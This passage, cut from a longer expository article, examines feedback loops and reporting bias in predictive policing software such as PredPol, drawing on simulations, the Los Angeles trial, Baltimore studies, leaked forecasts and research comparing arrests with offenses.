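| Highest and random | 609 and 7 | 98.9% | 61.0% |

The first area and the random area differ 87-fold in records but by a factor of less than 1.6 in estimated drug use. In both comparisons, patrols moved further toward the first area and away from the correct share without the repair, but toward the correct share with it.

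How quickly this happens depends on how fast the urn loses balls. If it never loses any, a patrol that starts from 609 and 379 incidents goes to the first area about 66% of the time after a year and 76% after ten years, on the average path. If 1% of the balls disappear each day, the total falls to a few hundred, new discoveries make up a larger part of it, and the odds in favor of the first area more than double every year. Police software that favors recent data, as PredPol does, would therefore concentrate patrols in one area faster than software that weights all years equally.

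Decay helps the repair for the same reason. Without decay, a patrol that starts with 609 recorded incidents in the first area and 7 in the second would still visit the first area about 96% of the time after a year of repaired records. Most discoveries would come from that area, the force would discard nearly all of them, and the few it added would hardly change a record that already had 609 incidents.

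Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with PredPol's published algorithm. They treated it as a black box and changed only which discovered incidents they fed into it. The algorithm produced the same runaway pattern when they fed it every discovery, but its forecasts stayed near the correct shares when they fed it the filtered discoveries. A police department could therefore apply the filter to software whose code it can't see.

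These simulations confirm that the mathematical results also hold for a more complicated forecasting formula. They can't show that the repair would work in Oakland, because the simulated officers find crime at exactly the rates used to define the correct answer.

### What officers find when they visit

For a discovered incident, the detection probability in the accounting identity is the chance that a patrol is present multiplied by the chance that officers who are present notice the violation. The repair divides out only the first. If more thorough searches make officers in A twice as likely to notice a violation as officers in B, the ratio of crime rates in the repaired record converges to twice the true ratio. Two identical districts would then appear to have 67% and 33% of the crime, and collecting more records would not correct the error.

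Wrong patrol probabilities cause the same error. Suppose the software sends the patrol to A half the time, but officers drift back to A after quiet shifts in B and spend two-thirds of their time there. The force weights discoveries using the planned 50%, so the extra time in A is recorded as extra crime. To use the correction, a department would need to know where its officers had actually been, for example from the location data of their cars.

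Discoveries may also fail to rise in proportion to patrols. Elzayn and colleagues compare two extremes for a force with many officers. In their random model, officers stop people at random, so doubling the officers in a district doubles the expected number of discoveries, and inverse weighting (dividing discoveries by the patrol level) works. In their precision model, each officer goes straight to an offender, so the number of discoveries equals the number of officers or the number of crimes, whichever is smaller. Ten officers then make ten discoveries whether a district has 12 crimes or 40, and inverse weighting gives the same result for both.

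In the precision model, the force learns the exact number of crimes only on days when it has officers to spare. Elzayn and colleagues prove that to guarantee nearly equal chances of discovery, whatever the pattern of crime, a learning method must on enough days send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents. A district of 10,000 people would need at least 5,000 officers on each of those days.

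If daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is completely determined by its average, the force can estimate how often 40 crimes occur from how often it sees three or four. A simple method then converges to the best fair allocation. Each day, the force estimates the averages from the censored counts and deploys officers as if the estimates were correct. Convergence isn't guaranteed if crime comes in bursts that don't fit a Poisson distribution.

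### Patrols that deter crime

The assumption that patrols don't affect crime is probably false. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 78 tests of sending police to small places with a lot of crime, and 62 of them reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomized experiments. The outcomes came largely from official records, and extra officers can discover more incidents even while conduct improves. The true reduction could therefore be larger than the recorded one, particularly for drug offenses.

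Deterrence counteracts the runaway in the original urn. Suppose a daily patrol in a district would cut its crime by some percentage, and less frequent patrols would cut it proportionally less. With the Oakland rates of 3.69 and 2.82, the first area's share of patrols stops short of 100% if daily patrols cut crime by more than about 24%. With a cut of 40%, its share would settle near 77%, where patrols have lowered its crime rate to the second area's. But Braga and colleagues call the average effect small, and it may well be too weak to stop the runaway.

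The repair works much better under deterrence than under uneven searching. With the same 40% cut, the repaired record would settle at 55.4% instead of 56.7%. Crime in the first area really has fallen further, so the difference isn't exactly an error. The weighted record measures how much crime there is under the current patrols, but the force can't use it to tell how much there would be if the patrols left.

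If the two districts border each other, a patrol in A might also lower the crime rate in B on days when nobody is in B to record the change. Braga and colleagues found that hot spots policing was more likely to reduce crime in surrounding areas than to push crime into them.

### Districts with little or no chance of a visit

Inverse weights grow as the chance of a visit shrinks. If the patrol visits a district with a crime rate of 10% on only 1% of days, each discovery there counts as 100. In about 69% of years, the patrol would find nothing and the estimated crime rate would be zero. In the other years, the estimate would be at least 27%. The estimates would average out to the correct 10% over many years, but each year's estimate would be badly wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues warn of the same instability for loans that the old policy rarely granted, and suggest pooling data from several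 past policies to reduce it.

The uncertainty of such an estimate is also harder than usual to calculate, because the visit probabilities depend on earlier discoveries and the observations therefore aren't independent. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, which deals with medical trials that shift patients toward treatments that seem to work, points out that the standard large-sample theory for inverse weighting doesn't apply in this situation. The paper adjusts the weights to obtain valid results. If a police department calculated ordinary margins of error for its repaired records, those margins could be too narrow.

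The repair fails when the chance of a visit is zero, because the weight would be one divided by zero. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, also about clinical trials, notes that a larger sample doesn't help if some kinds of people are certain to go unobserved. Similarly, we would learn nothing about B from ten more years of patrols in A if no patrol ever went to B.

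This can easily happen when software ranks places and commanders patrol only the top of the list. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lent only to people above a fixed credit score, then trained a model on their repayments and used it to choose borrowers. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a bank that starts out too strict and keeps using firm cutoffs never finds the best policy. If its model makes no mistakes on the borrowers it accepted, the bank has no reason to try anyone else.

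The requirement is only that every place has some chance of a visit, and even a fixed schedule that reserves every hundredth shift for low-ranked places can meet it. Nobody has to assign patrols by coin toss or, in another of Kilbertus and colleagues' examples, release defendants that way. Elzayn and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their allocation method. If the estimates would leave some district with no officers, the force repeats the previous day's allocation, in which every district had at least one. Otherwise an estimate that was too low by accident could stay too low forever.

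In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how badly a model can go wrong when decision-makers repeatedly retrain it on only the cases they accepted. In their example, full data would put the model's single parameter at one end of its permitted range. The accepted cases all have the same type and the same outcome, and retraining on them puts the parameter at the opposite end. Selection alone causes this error, since nobody in the example changes their behavior in response to the model.

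Valdrighi and colleagues use a firm cutoff, so they can't use inverse weighting. They ask the decision-maker for upper and lower limits on the probability of each outcome among the rejected cases, and train the model against a near-worst case within those limits. They prove that one round of retraining then gives a result within a certain distance of the one full data would give. The distance shrinks when there are fewer unobserved cases or tighter limits. In lending simulations, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on everyone.

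For the two districts, this approach would replace a single estimate with a range. Suppose the force knows that A's crime rate is 10%, has never patrolled B, and is confident from other evidence, such as a victim survey, that B's rate is between 5% and 20%. A's true share of the crime is then between 33% and 67%. A few visits to B would narrow that range, but more arrests in A could not.

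## Patrol software tested in Los Angeles and Baltimore

The closest thing to an experiment on whether patrol software has these effects in a working police department comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the city's police department received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet on a side. Their commanders encouraged them to spend any spare time in the boxes. A random draw each day decided whether the officers got boxes chosen by PredPol's algorithm or by a police analyst, and they weren't told that there were two kinds of map. The algorithm used the same formula that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records.

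Both kinds of map targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which historically made up as much as 60% of the city's serious crime. The trial was originally meant to test whether the algorithm's maps reduced crime. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

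### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined whom the police had arrested on the same days. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders. The table gives each group's share of the arrests, with the North Hollywood count for algorithm days scaled up to match the number of analyst days.

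| Division | Map chosen by | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 1,016 | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 1,092 | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1,614 | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,531 | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 2,840 | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 2,702 | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

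The shares hardly differ. If the choice of map had no effect on who was arrested, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time (p = 0.6957). The total number of arrests didn't change significantly in any division either.

These totals cover whole divisions, though, and about 94% of the arrests on algorithm days took place outside the boxes, so most of the comparison concerns police work that neither map directed. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. The Black share of those arrests rose from 70% to 76% in Southwest and from 6% to 15% in Foothill, and stayed at 26% in North Hollywood. The numbers are small (Foothill's boxes had two arrests of Black people on analyst days and nine on algorithm days), so these differences could easily be chance, but the trial also can't rule out a moderate bias inside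 the boxes.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the algorithm's more accurate targeting. Its boxes contained two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes, and the number of arrests per reported crime was lower in Foothill and about the same elsewhere. This is plausible, but the counts of arrests and reported crimes both come from police records. If officers record more incidents and make more arrests in the boxes where they spend time, the ratio can stay level while enforcement rises.

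### Two maps from the same files

The analysts used whatever data and intelligence their division had, so both kinds of map drew on the same police department's records. If two neighborhoods have the same number of burglaries but residents of one report them twice as often, both the algorithm and a competent analyst will put more boxes in that neighborhood. Arrests will then look much the same whichever map officers use, and the trial will find no difference, just as it would if both maps were perfectly accurate.

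Based on the Los Angeles result, switching from analysts to PredPol probably won't change the ethnic mix of arrests much, but the result doesn't show whether that mix matches who commits crimes. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and give the example of Black and Latino people being arrested out of proportion to their share of offending. Testing for that would have required a measure of crime from outside the department's files, such as a victim survey of the three divisions. Adding days with randomly chosen patrol boxes would also have helped, by showing what officers find in places that neither map selected.

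The design also can't reveal a feedback loop. Whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day was presumably in the files the next morning, when both the algorithm and the analyst used them to make new maps, so a loop that built up over months would have affected algorithm days and analyst days alike.

The loop may be weak for these crimes anyway, since most of the records come from victims. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any self-reinforcement would favor places where residents are calling for help. They don't extend this argument to other inputs, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecasts discretionary crimes or arrests.

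### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

A simulation can follow the loop for any length of time and compare methods that no city would run side by side. Police in Baltimore, Maryland, began adopting predictive policing around 2018. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used the city's published crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 1, 2019.

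They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, a simpler practice in which officers are sent wherever recent crime has been densest. They mapped crime density with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill at the site of each past crime and adds up the hills. One version used the last month of records, and the other started from a year of records, as PredPol did. Unlike PredPol, the density maps give every crime in their window equal weight.

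Each method ran in eight settings, 20 times in each. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and records with or without residents' reports. In a neighborhood with *k* officers, the police detect each crime with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

where *p*, the chance that a single officer notices the crime, is 0.5. When residents' reports count, each crime also has a 40% chance of entering the record that way, a figure based on national reporting rates. Combining the two gives the chance that a crime gets into the data for the next day's forecast.

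| Officers in the neighborhood | Detection only | Detection and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 92.5% |

A neighborhood with no officers adds nothing to the new data if only crimes detected by officers are counted, but if reported crimes are counted too, it produces nearly half as many entries per crime as a neighborhood with two officers.

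PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, with accuracy measured as the share of all crimes that the simulated police detected. It was also usually the fairest. In five settings, the average share of officers differed least between Black and white neighborhoods under PredPol. When Semsar and colleagues divided each neighborhood's share of officers by its share of crime, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in six settings. It also spread officers most evenly across individual neighborhoods in six settings, and the one-month density map spread them least evenly in all eight.

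The accuracy result partly reflects the detection rule. Two officers in a neighborhood with ten crimes detect 7.5 of them on average, but the same two officers split between two such neighborhoods detect ten. A method that spreads officers out will therefore tend to score well even if its forecasts are no better. This may be why Semsar and colleagues found that accuracy was associated with evenness across neighborhoods, particularly when there were 400 officers, but not with racial fairness.

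PredPol's lead shrank as the simulation went on. By the last day the one-year density map was the most accurate method in six settings. The next table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew over the 300 days.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers across neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Officers per crime, Black and white neighborhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |
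| Share of officers, Black and white neighborhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's inequality also grew faster than that of the other methods on most of these measures. The one-year map changed slowest across neighborhoods, probably because a few weeks of skewed detections are a small part of a long record. Semsar and colleagues think the ranking of the two methods could reverse in a longer run. They advise Baltimore to monitor how such a system changes over time, even though PredPol was better on average over 300 days.

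Some of the settings in which racial inequality shrank aren't reassuring either. In each of them, patrols were moving from the neighborhoods of the group that had more police at the start toward those of the other group. This narrowed the gap, but it could open again in the opposite direction.

### Trends toward white neighborhoods

When PredPol used aggravated assault records, its patrols drifted toward Black neighborhoods, as readers of the Oakland study would expect. They drifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings when it used all crime records. The neighborhoods that PredPol then most often gave a larger share of police than of crime included Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn, which are mostly white, and Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill, which are mostly Black.

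Despite the drift, Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. But the reversal shows that nothing in the formula favors patrols in Black neighborhoods. It allocates patrols based on the records it gets, and thefts and assaults probably cluster in different parts of the city. Lum and Isaac's result for Oakland came from drug records, and there is no reason to expect a drift in the same direction from records of all crime.

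### Recorded crime in place of true crime

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of the Baltimore study, which is that the simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of the crimes that happened. Suppose that two neighborhoods each had 100 burglaries, and the police recorded 80 in one and 40 in the other. The simulation would treat 80 and 40 as the true numbers, so a method that sent twice as many officers to the first neighborhood would get a perfect score for equal police per crime, even though both neighborhoods had the same number of burglaries. The simulation can measure how far patrols drift from the old records, but it can't measure how accurately those records reflected the crimes that happened.

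It also gives every neighborhood and every type of crime the same 40% chance of a report, so the reports are an even sample of the crimes in the file and move the forecasts back toward the pattern of crime in that file. If residents of some neighborhoods report crime less often, as Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues assumed in a simulation of Bogotá, the reports add their own bias.

Like the urn model, the simulation assumes that patrols don't deter anyone and that officers are equally observant everywhere. In practice, officers may be more suspicious inside a box the software has marked as dangerous, which would add to the feedback.

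### Bias from the data or from the model

Researchers disagree about the source of bias in these simulations. Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data. According to Semsar and colleagues' summary of that study, two different forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there. The simulation did not add patrol findings to the records, so the error was present from the start.

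Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, blamed the model. They pointed out that PredPol's formula assumes the "near repeat" theory of crime, that one burglary makes others nearby more likely for a while. To see what the formula does when the theory is false, they scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells. Each crime had a 30% chance of being recorded, and they raised that chance in cells with high forecasts to represent patrols.

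After 48 simulated days, the cells had split into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one, although crime was equally likely everywhere. Cells that happened to have a few extra crimes early on received patrols, and the records those patrols added kept the cells' forecasts high. This feedback loop was visible by day 10. Early chance differences also became lasting ones in the urn with equal crime rates.

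But Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which patrols added nothing to the record. PredPol correctly treated the random crimes as background, and no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues object that this test changed the data and kept the model the same, so it hardly supports the claim that the model is at fault. The objection seems right, because the formula produced hot spots from random crimes only when it was trained on records that its own forecasts had changed.

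The two sides are mostly describing different errors. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, detection differs between districts from the start, while in Chapman and colleagues' it starts out equal and the forecasts make it diverge. This divergence requires both a formula that follows past records and patrols that add to them. When Chapman and colleagues raised the background rate of recording and lowered the maximum that patrols could add, the cells no longer diverged. The share of records that comes from patrols therefore matters a great deal in a real city.

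*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the explanation that similar mathematics works for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake enters the data whether or not anyone predicted it. The primer also notes that PredPol set its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data. A burst of unusual enforcement should therefore stop affecting those parameters within about six months, unless new patrols keep producing similar entries.

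### 5.9 million forecasts

Until 2021 outsiders could study PredPol only through simulations, because the company didn't release its forecasts. Then Gizmodo and The Markup, a nonprofit news organization that covers technology, found millions of them on an unsecured server. The two outlets analyzed 5.9 million forecasts, made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties, and compared them with census data on who lived in each area.

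In 32 of the 38 places, the neighborhoods with the most forecasts had a larger proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. White residents were overrepresented in those neighborhoods in eight places, and low-income households in 27. Across all neighborhoods, the relationship between forecasts and race was weaker, with a median correlation of 0.16 between the number of forecasts and the Black share of residents, and −0.26 for the white share.

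These figures show whom the forecasts affected, but they don't show that the forecasts were wrong, because The Markup had no independent measure of crime in those neighborhoods. MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that residents of the areas with more boxes reported more crime.

The Markup points out that crime reporting varies between groups. In US government surveys, white victims of violence are less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Some of the gaps in the forecasts are much larger. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for a low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Unequal reporting can't directly account for much of that gap, but a ranked list can magnify a small difference, because a block that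 ranks slightly higher every day makes the list every day.

MacDonald again said that the company relied on victims' reports, but police and experts told The Markup that the data feeds also included incidents reported by officers. Elgin's deputy police chief said that arrests at the housing complex went into the algorithm along with emergency calls. Four places used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice, though the police chief in one of them, Piscataway, New Jersey, didn't recall receiving that advice. PredPol's defense rests on the distinction between reported and discovered incidents, which was therefore less strict in practice than in the Los Angeles trial.

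There is little sign that the forecasts changed what officers did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. The most-targeted neighborhoods had high arrest rates in general, so the software seems to have mostly recommended places where police were already making arrests.

### Plainfield's unused forecasts

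Of the 38 places, only Plainfield, New Jersey, provided usable records of when officers had visited the boxes. Officers had visited 129 of 23,760, and officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department never used the software to direct patrols. Patrols could therefore hardly have deterred the crimes that PredPol forecast, which made Plainfield a convenient place to check the forecasts' accuracy.

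The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the 23,631 forecasts for unvisited boxes with crime reports from the same ten months. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or below 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

The rate is low partly because PredPol made far more forecasts than there were crimes. It made about 80 forecasts a day, while the city had 336 relevant crimes in the whole period, or roughly one a day. If each crime could match only one forecast, about 1.4% of forecasts would have been correct even if PredPol had predicted every crime. Only 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, occurred where and when PredPol had forecast them, which is more informative than the low rate.

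The test also counts only reported crimes. If victims reported 40% of crimes, and PredPol forecast the unreported ones equally well, its true success rate would still be only about 1%. But these data can't show whether it forecast unreported crimes better or worse than reported ones.

The feedback loop depends on officers following the forecasts. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, but its officers ignored the boxes it marked. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations. In such a department, the loop may hardly operate even if it develops quickly in a simulation, although officers can still return to the same blocks out of habit.

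### Patrol software and the law in 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving Geolitica's customers to a SoundThinking product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the number of customers for its patrol software, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024, and named the police in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana, among its users.

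The European Union's AI Act treats forecasts about people more strictly than forecasts about places. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban doesn't cover maps like PredPol's, which rank places. The Act classes various other police uses as high-risk and requires impact assessments, transparency and human oversight for them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict.

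The Act doesn't apply in Britain, where the rules for police use of AI are mostly voluntary. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate possible uses of AI. All the groups that rated hot spot maps called them a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, while risk scores for individuals were called unacceptable by all the groups that rated them.

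A 2026 investigation by 404 Media, quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, found that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers. The units pass the leads to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. Whatever officers find in those cars is a discovered incident, and the records can't show how often they would have found the same things in cars they didn't stop.

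## Victims' reports in Bogotá and arrests for violent crime in the United States

Critics and defenders of patrol software often agree that victims' reports are better training data than arrests, since they don't depend directly on patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites research in which police learned of about 80% of reported crimes from victims or witnesses and about 6% from officers on the scene. PredPol relied on victims' reports, but the company's Jeff Brantingham told MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, that "All data has some bias."

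With victims' reports, the detection probability in the accounting identity is the chance that somebody reports the crime. A forecast based on these reports will underestimate crime more in areas where residents are less willing to report it.

### Simulated crime in Bogotá

Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova tested what happens when victims' willingness to report crime varies, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). Residents of each district of Bogotá, Colombia, had said in a survey whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The researchers used the victimization rates to simulate crimes across a map of the city, then deleted crimes at random so that the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained a hotspot model of PredPol's type on the remaining crimes.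 Because the crimes were simulated, they could compare the predicted hotspots with the true ones.

In one district where victims reported few crimes, the model predicted only about a fifth of the true hotspots. In another, where they reported many, it predicted about 20% more hotspots than there were. Predicted hotspots shifted from high-crime districts with little reporting to districts with more reporting, including some with only moderate crime.

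For example, if one block has ten robberies a month and its residents report 20% of them, while another has six and its residents report 50%, the police hear of two robberies on the first block and three on the second. Software with one patrol to assign would then send it to the second block, even though that block is safer. If residents of both blocks reported the same share, the first block would usually rank higher.

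The simulation had no patrol feedback, so the error wouldn't grow by itself. But in a real city, officers sent to the high-reporting districts might find more offenses there and widen the gap.

The study assumes that everyone in a district reports crime at the same rate, so real differences between neighboring streets could make the errors larger or smaller. It did not audit any map that police in Bogotá used.

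### Deportation fears and unreported crime

If Black, Latino and poorer victims in the United States call the police more often, as The Markup reported, forecasts based on reports would lead to somewhat too many patrols in their neighborhoods. But average reporting rates like these can change within a few years.

Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, studied what changed after the introduction of a federal program called Secure Communities. From 2008, the program sent the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities, who could ask the jail to hold the person for deportation. The program reached counties at different times, so the researchers could use the National Crime Victimization Survey to compare people in counties that had joined with people of the same ethnicity in counties that hadn't yet.

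Before the program, Hispanic victims reported 33% of crimes to the police. Afterward the rate fell by nine percentage points, which the study describes as a 30% decline. The share of Hispanic people who became victims in a given month rose by 16%, from a base of 0.9%. Neither figure changed for non-Hispanic people overall. Earlier studies based on police records had found no effect on crime, and Gonçalves and colleagues also found no change when they counted only the crimes that victims had reported to the police.

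Multiplying the two average effects (1.16 × 0.70) would imply about 19% fewer reported crimes against Hispanic people, so the flat record doesn't prove that the effects cancel exactly. Either way, victims' reports used to train a forecasting model would have shown no increase in these communities while crime there was rising.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the drop in reporting caused most of the rise in crime, since offenders ran less risk when they picked victims who wouldn't call the police. Groups of counties where reporting fell further also had larger increases in victimization. Hispanic people's share of arrests fell, which counts against the explanation that job losses had pushed more Hispanic people into crime. But as with all arrest data, this change may reflect reporting rather than offending. If Hispanic offenders mostly have Hispanic victims, and those victims stop calling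 the police, the Hispanic share of arrests will fall even if nobody's offending has changed.

A later version of the paper, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), calculates that a 10% decline in reporting raises offending by 7.9%. On that estimate, reported crimes would fall by about 3% (0.90 × 1.079 = 0.97), so a police chief who judged the policy by the department's figures would see a small improvement.

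### A model that estimates reporting rates

If reporting rates differ, engineers might try to estimate them and correct the forecast. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* does this for Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, with crime records from 2020. Its neural network has two branches. One predicts the true number of crimes in a census tract from past crime records and mobile phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the tract's reporting rate from social conditions, which for property crime are poverty and unemployment. During training, the network multiplies the two outputs and adjusts both branches until the product matches the number of crimes on record. To forecast crime, it uses only the first branch.

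The records determine only the product of crime and reporting, just as arrest records couldn't separate conduct from detection in districts A and B. The network produces a single split between the two because its designers allowed poverty to affect reporting but gave the crime branch no direct information about poverty. If poverty also raises the amount of crime, or if poor residents report more than others, as in the US averages above, the split can be wrong even though the network still fits the records well.

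The corrected forecasts were fairer across racial and ethnic groups but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the test compared forecasts with reported crimes, so a correct prediction of an unreported burglary would have counted as an error. The gain in fairness has a similar weakness, since three of the four fairness measures also treat the police record as the truth. A victim survey with enough respondents in each tract would settle both questions, but the national survey is far too small for that.

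### Arrests compared with victims' descriptions

Arrests for violent crime can be checked in a different way, because the victim usually sees the offender. In the FBI's incident-based reporting system, local police submit an entry for each offense they know about, with the victim's description of the offender and a note of any arrest. They submit the entry even if they never catch anyone, so researchers can calculate how often an offense with a described offender leads to an arrest.

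In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Riccardo Fogliato, Alice Xiang and colleagues examined how well arrests stand in for offenses, using records from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016. They were concerned with the risk scores that courts use when deciding whom to release. Developers build these scores to predict a new arrest, and some prefer arrests for violent crime because they think police discretion affects those less.

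Arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar for murder and forcible rape. For assault and robbery, they were generally higher for white offenders. Much of that gap arose because jurisdictions with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per offense.

Geography alone can produce a racial gap in arrest rates. In a hypothetical example, police in one town make an arrest in 50% of assaults and police in another in 30%, regardless of the offender's race. If 80% of the white offenders and 30% of the Black offenders are in the first town, police arrest 46% of the white offenders overall and 36% of the Black offenders.

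These results contradict the claim that police over-record all offending by Black people. That claim fits drug possession, where a record begins with an officer's decision to look. An assault record begins with a victim, and the police then have to find the offender. Where they often fail, arrests understate violence. Estimating the racial mix of robbers from robbery arrests would put the Black share too low.

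Much of the difference is between places, so the pattern doesn't show that police are lenient toward Black offenders. In places with few arrests, the low number is a form of neglect toward victims. The records don't show whether the cause is heavy caseloads, reluctant witnesses or less effort by detectives.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) makes a similar comparison, between the people arrested that year and the offenders whom victims described in the national survey. It covers rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault.

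| Group | Share of offenders victims described | Share of offenders in crimes reported to police | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

The white and Black shares of arrests did not differ significantly from those groups' shares of offenders. The Hispanic share of arrests was significantly higher, but Beck cautions that victims often couldn't tell whether an attacker was Hispanic. In the point estimates, the Black share is lower among arrests than among offenders in reported crimes, which agrees with the incident data. National shares can still hide local bias if some departments arrest too many Black suspects for violence and others too few.

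### Correcting for violence that nobody reported

The incident file shows which known offenses ended without an arrest, but it doesn't include offenses that victims never reported, so it can't be used to tell whether victims report Black and white offenders equally often. It also doesn't name the offender in an unsolved offense, so a court couldn't use it to find out whether a released defendant had offended again without being caught.

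In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) used 11,145 incidents from the victim survey to model how the chance that a crime is reported depends on its type, any injury, the weapon, the place and the people involved. They then weighted about 3.3 million police entries by the inverse of this estimated chance, so an assault of a kind that victims report half the time counts as two. The repair of the patrol records used the same inverse-probability weighting, but with the chance of a patrol's visit instead of the chance of a report.

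| Offense | Offender | Police learn of it | Arrests per known offense | Arrests per offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense | Black | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| Sex offense | White | 19% | 24% | 5% |
| Robbery | Black | 55% | 17% | 9% |
| Robbery | White | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | Black | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | White | 60% | 56% | 34% |
| Simple assault | Black | 47% | 38% | 18% |
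| Simple assault | White | 45% | 50% | 22% |

Victims reported Black offenders slightly more often, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The estimates for sex offenses provide little evidence because they are so imprecise, with standard errors on reporting of 17 to 19 percentage points. The gap in arrests is large for robbery. If Black and white offenders had each committed 100 robberies, the police would have made about nine arrests of Black offenders and 17 of white offenders, so 65% of those arrested would be white.

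Fogliato and colleagues then compared offenses that were alike in other respects, such as injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, the state and the size of the population the police served. The difference for assaults disappeared on average, but white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assaults on Black victims. For assaults on white victims, there was hardly any difference. For robbery, the odds of arrest remained 23% higher for white offenders. The 2021 paper had already found that the choice of statistical model could change the size of a racial gap and even reverse it, so the raw pattern in the table is better established than any single adjusted figure.

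The correction depends on assumptions that neither source can confirm. Assaults with the same listed characteristics must have the same chance of being reported in the survey as in the police file, and every kind of offense must have some chance of being reported. The survey has little information about location, so if victims in one city have stopped calling the police, as Hispanic victims did under Secure Communities, the weights won't reflect it. The two sources also differ in ways that are hard to explain. Victims knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey but in 85% of those in the police data. The method also assumes that police record every offense they hear about. They don't, so Fogliato and colleagues treat their arrest rates as upper limits.

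### Crimes for which records are a good guide

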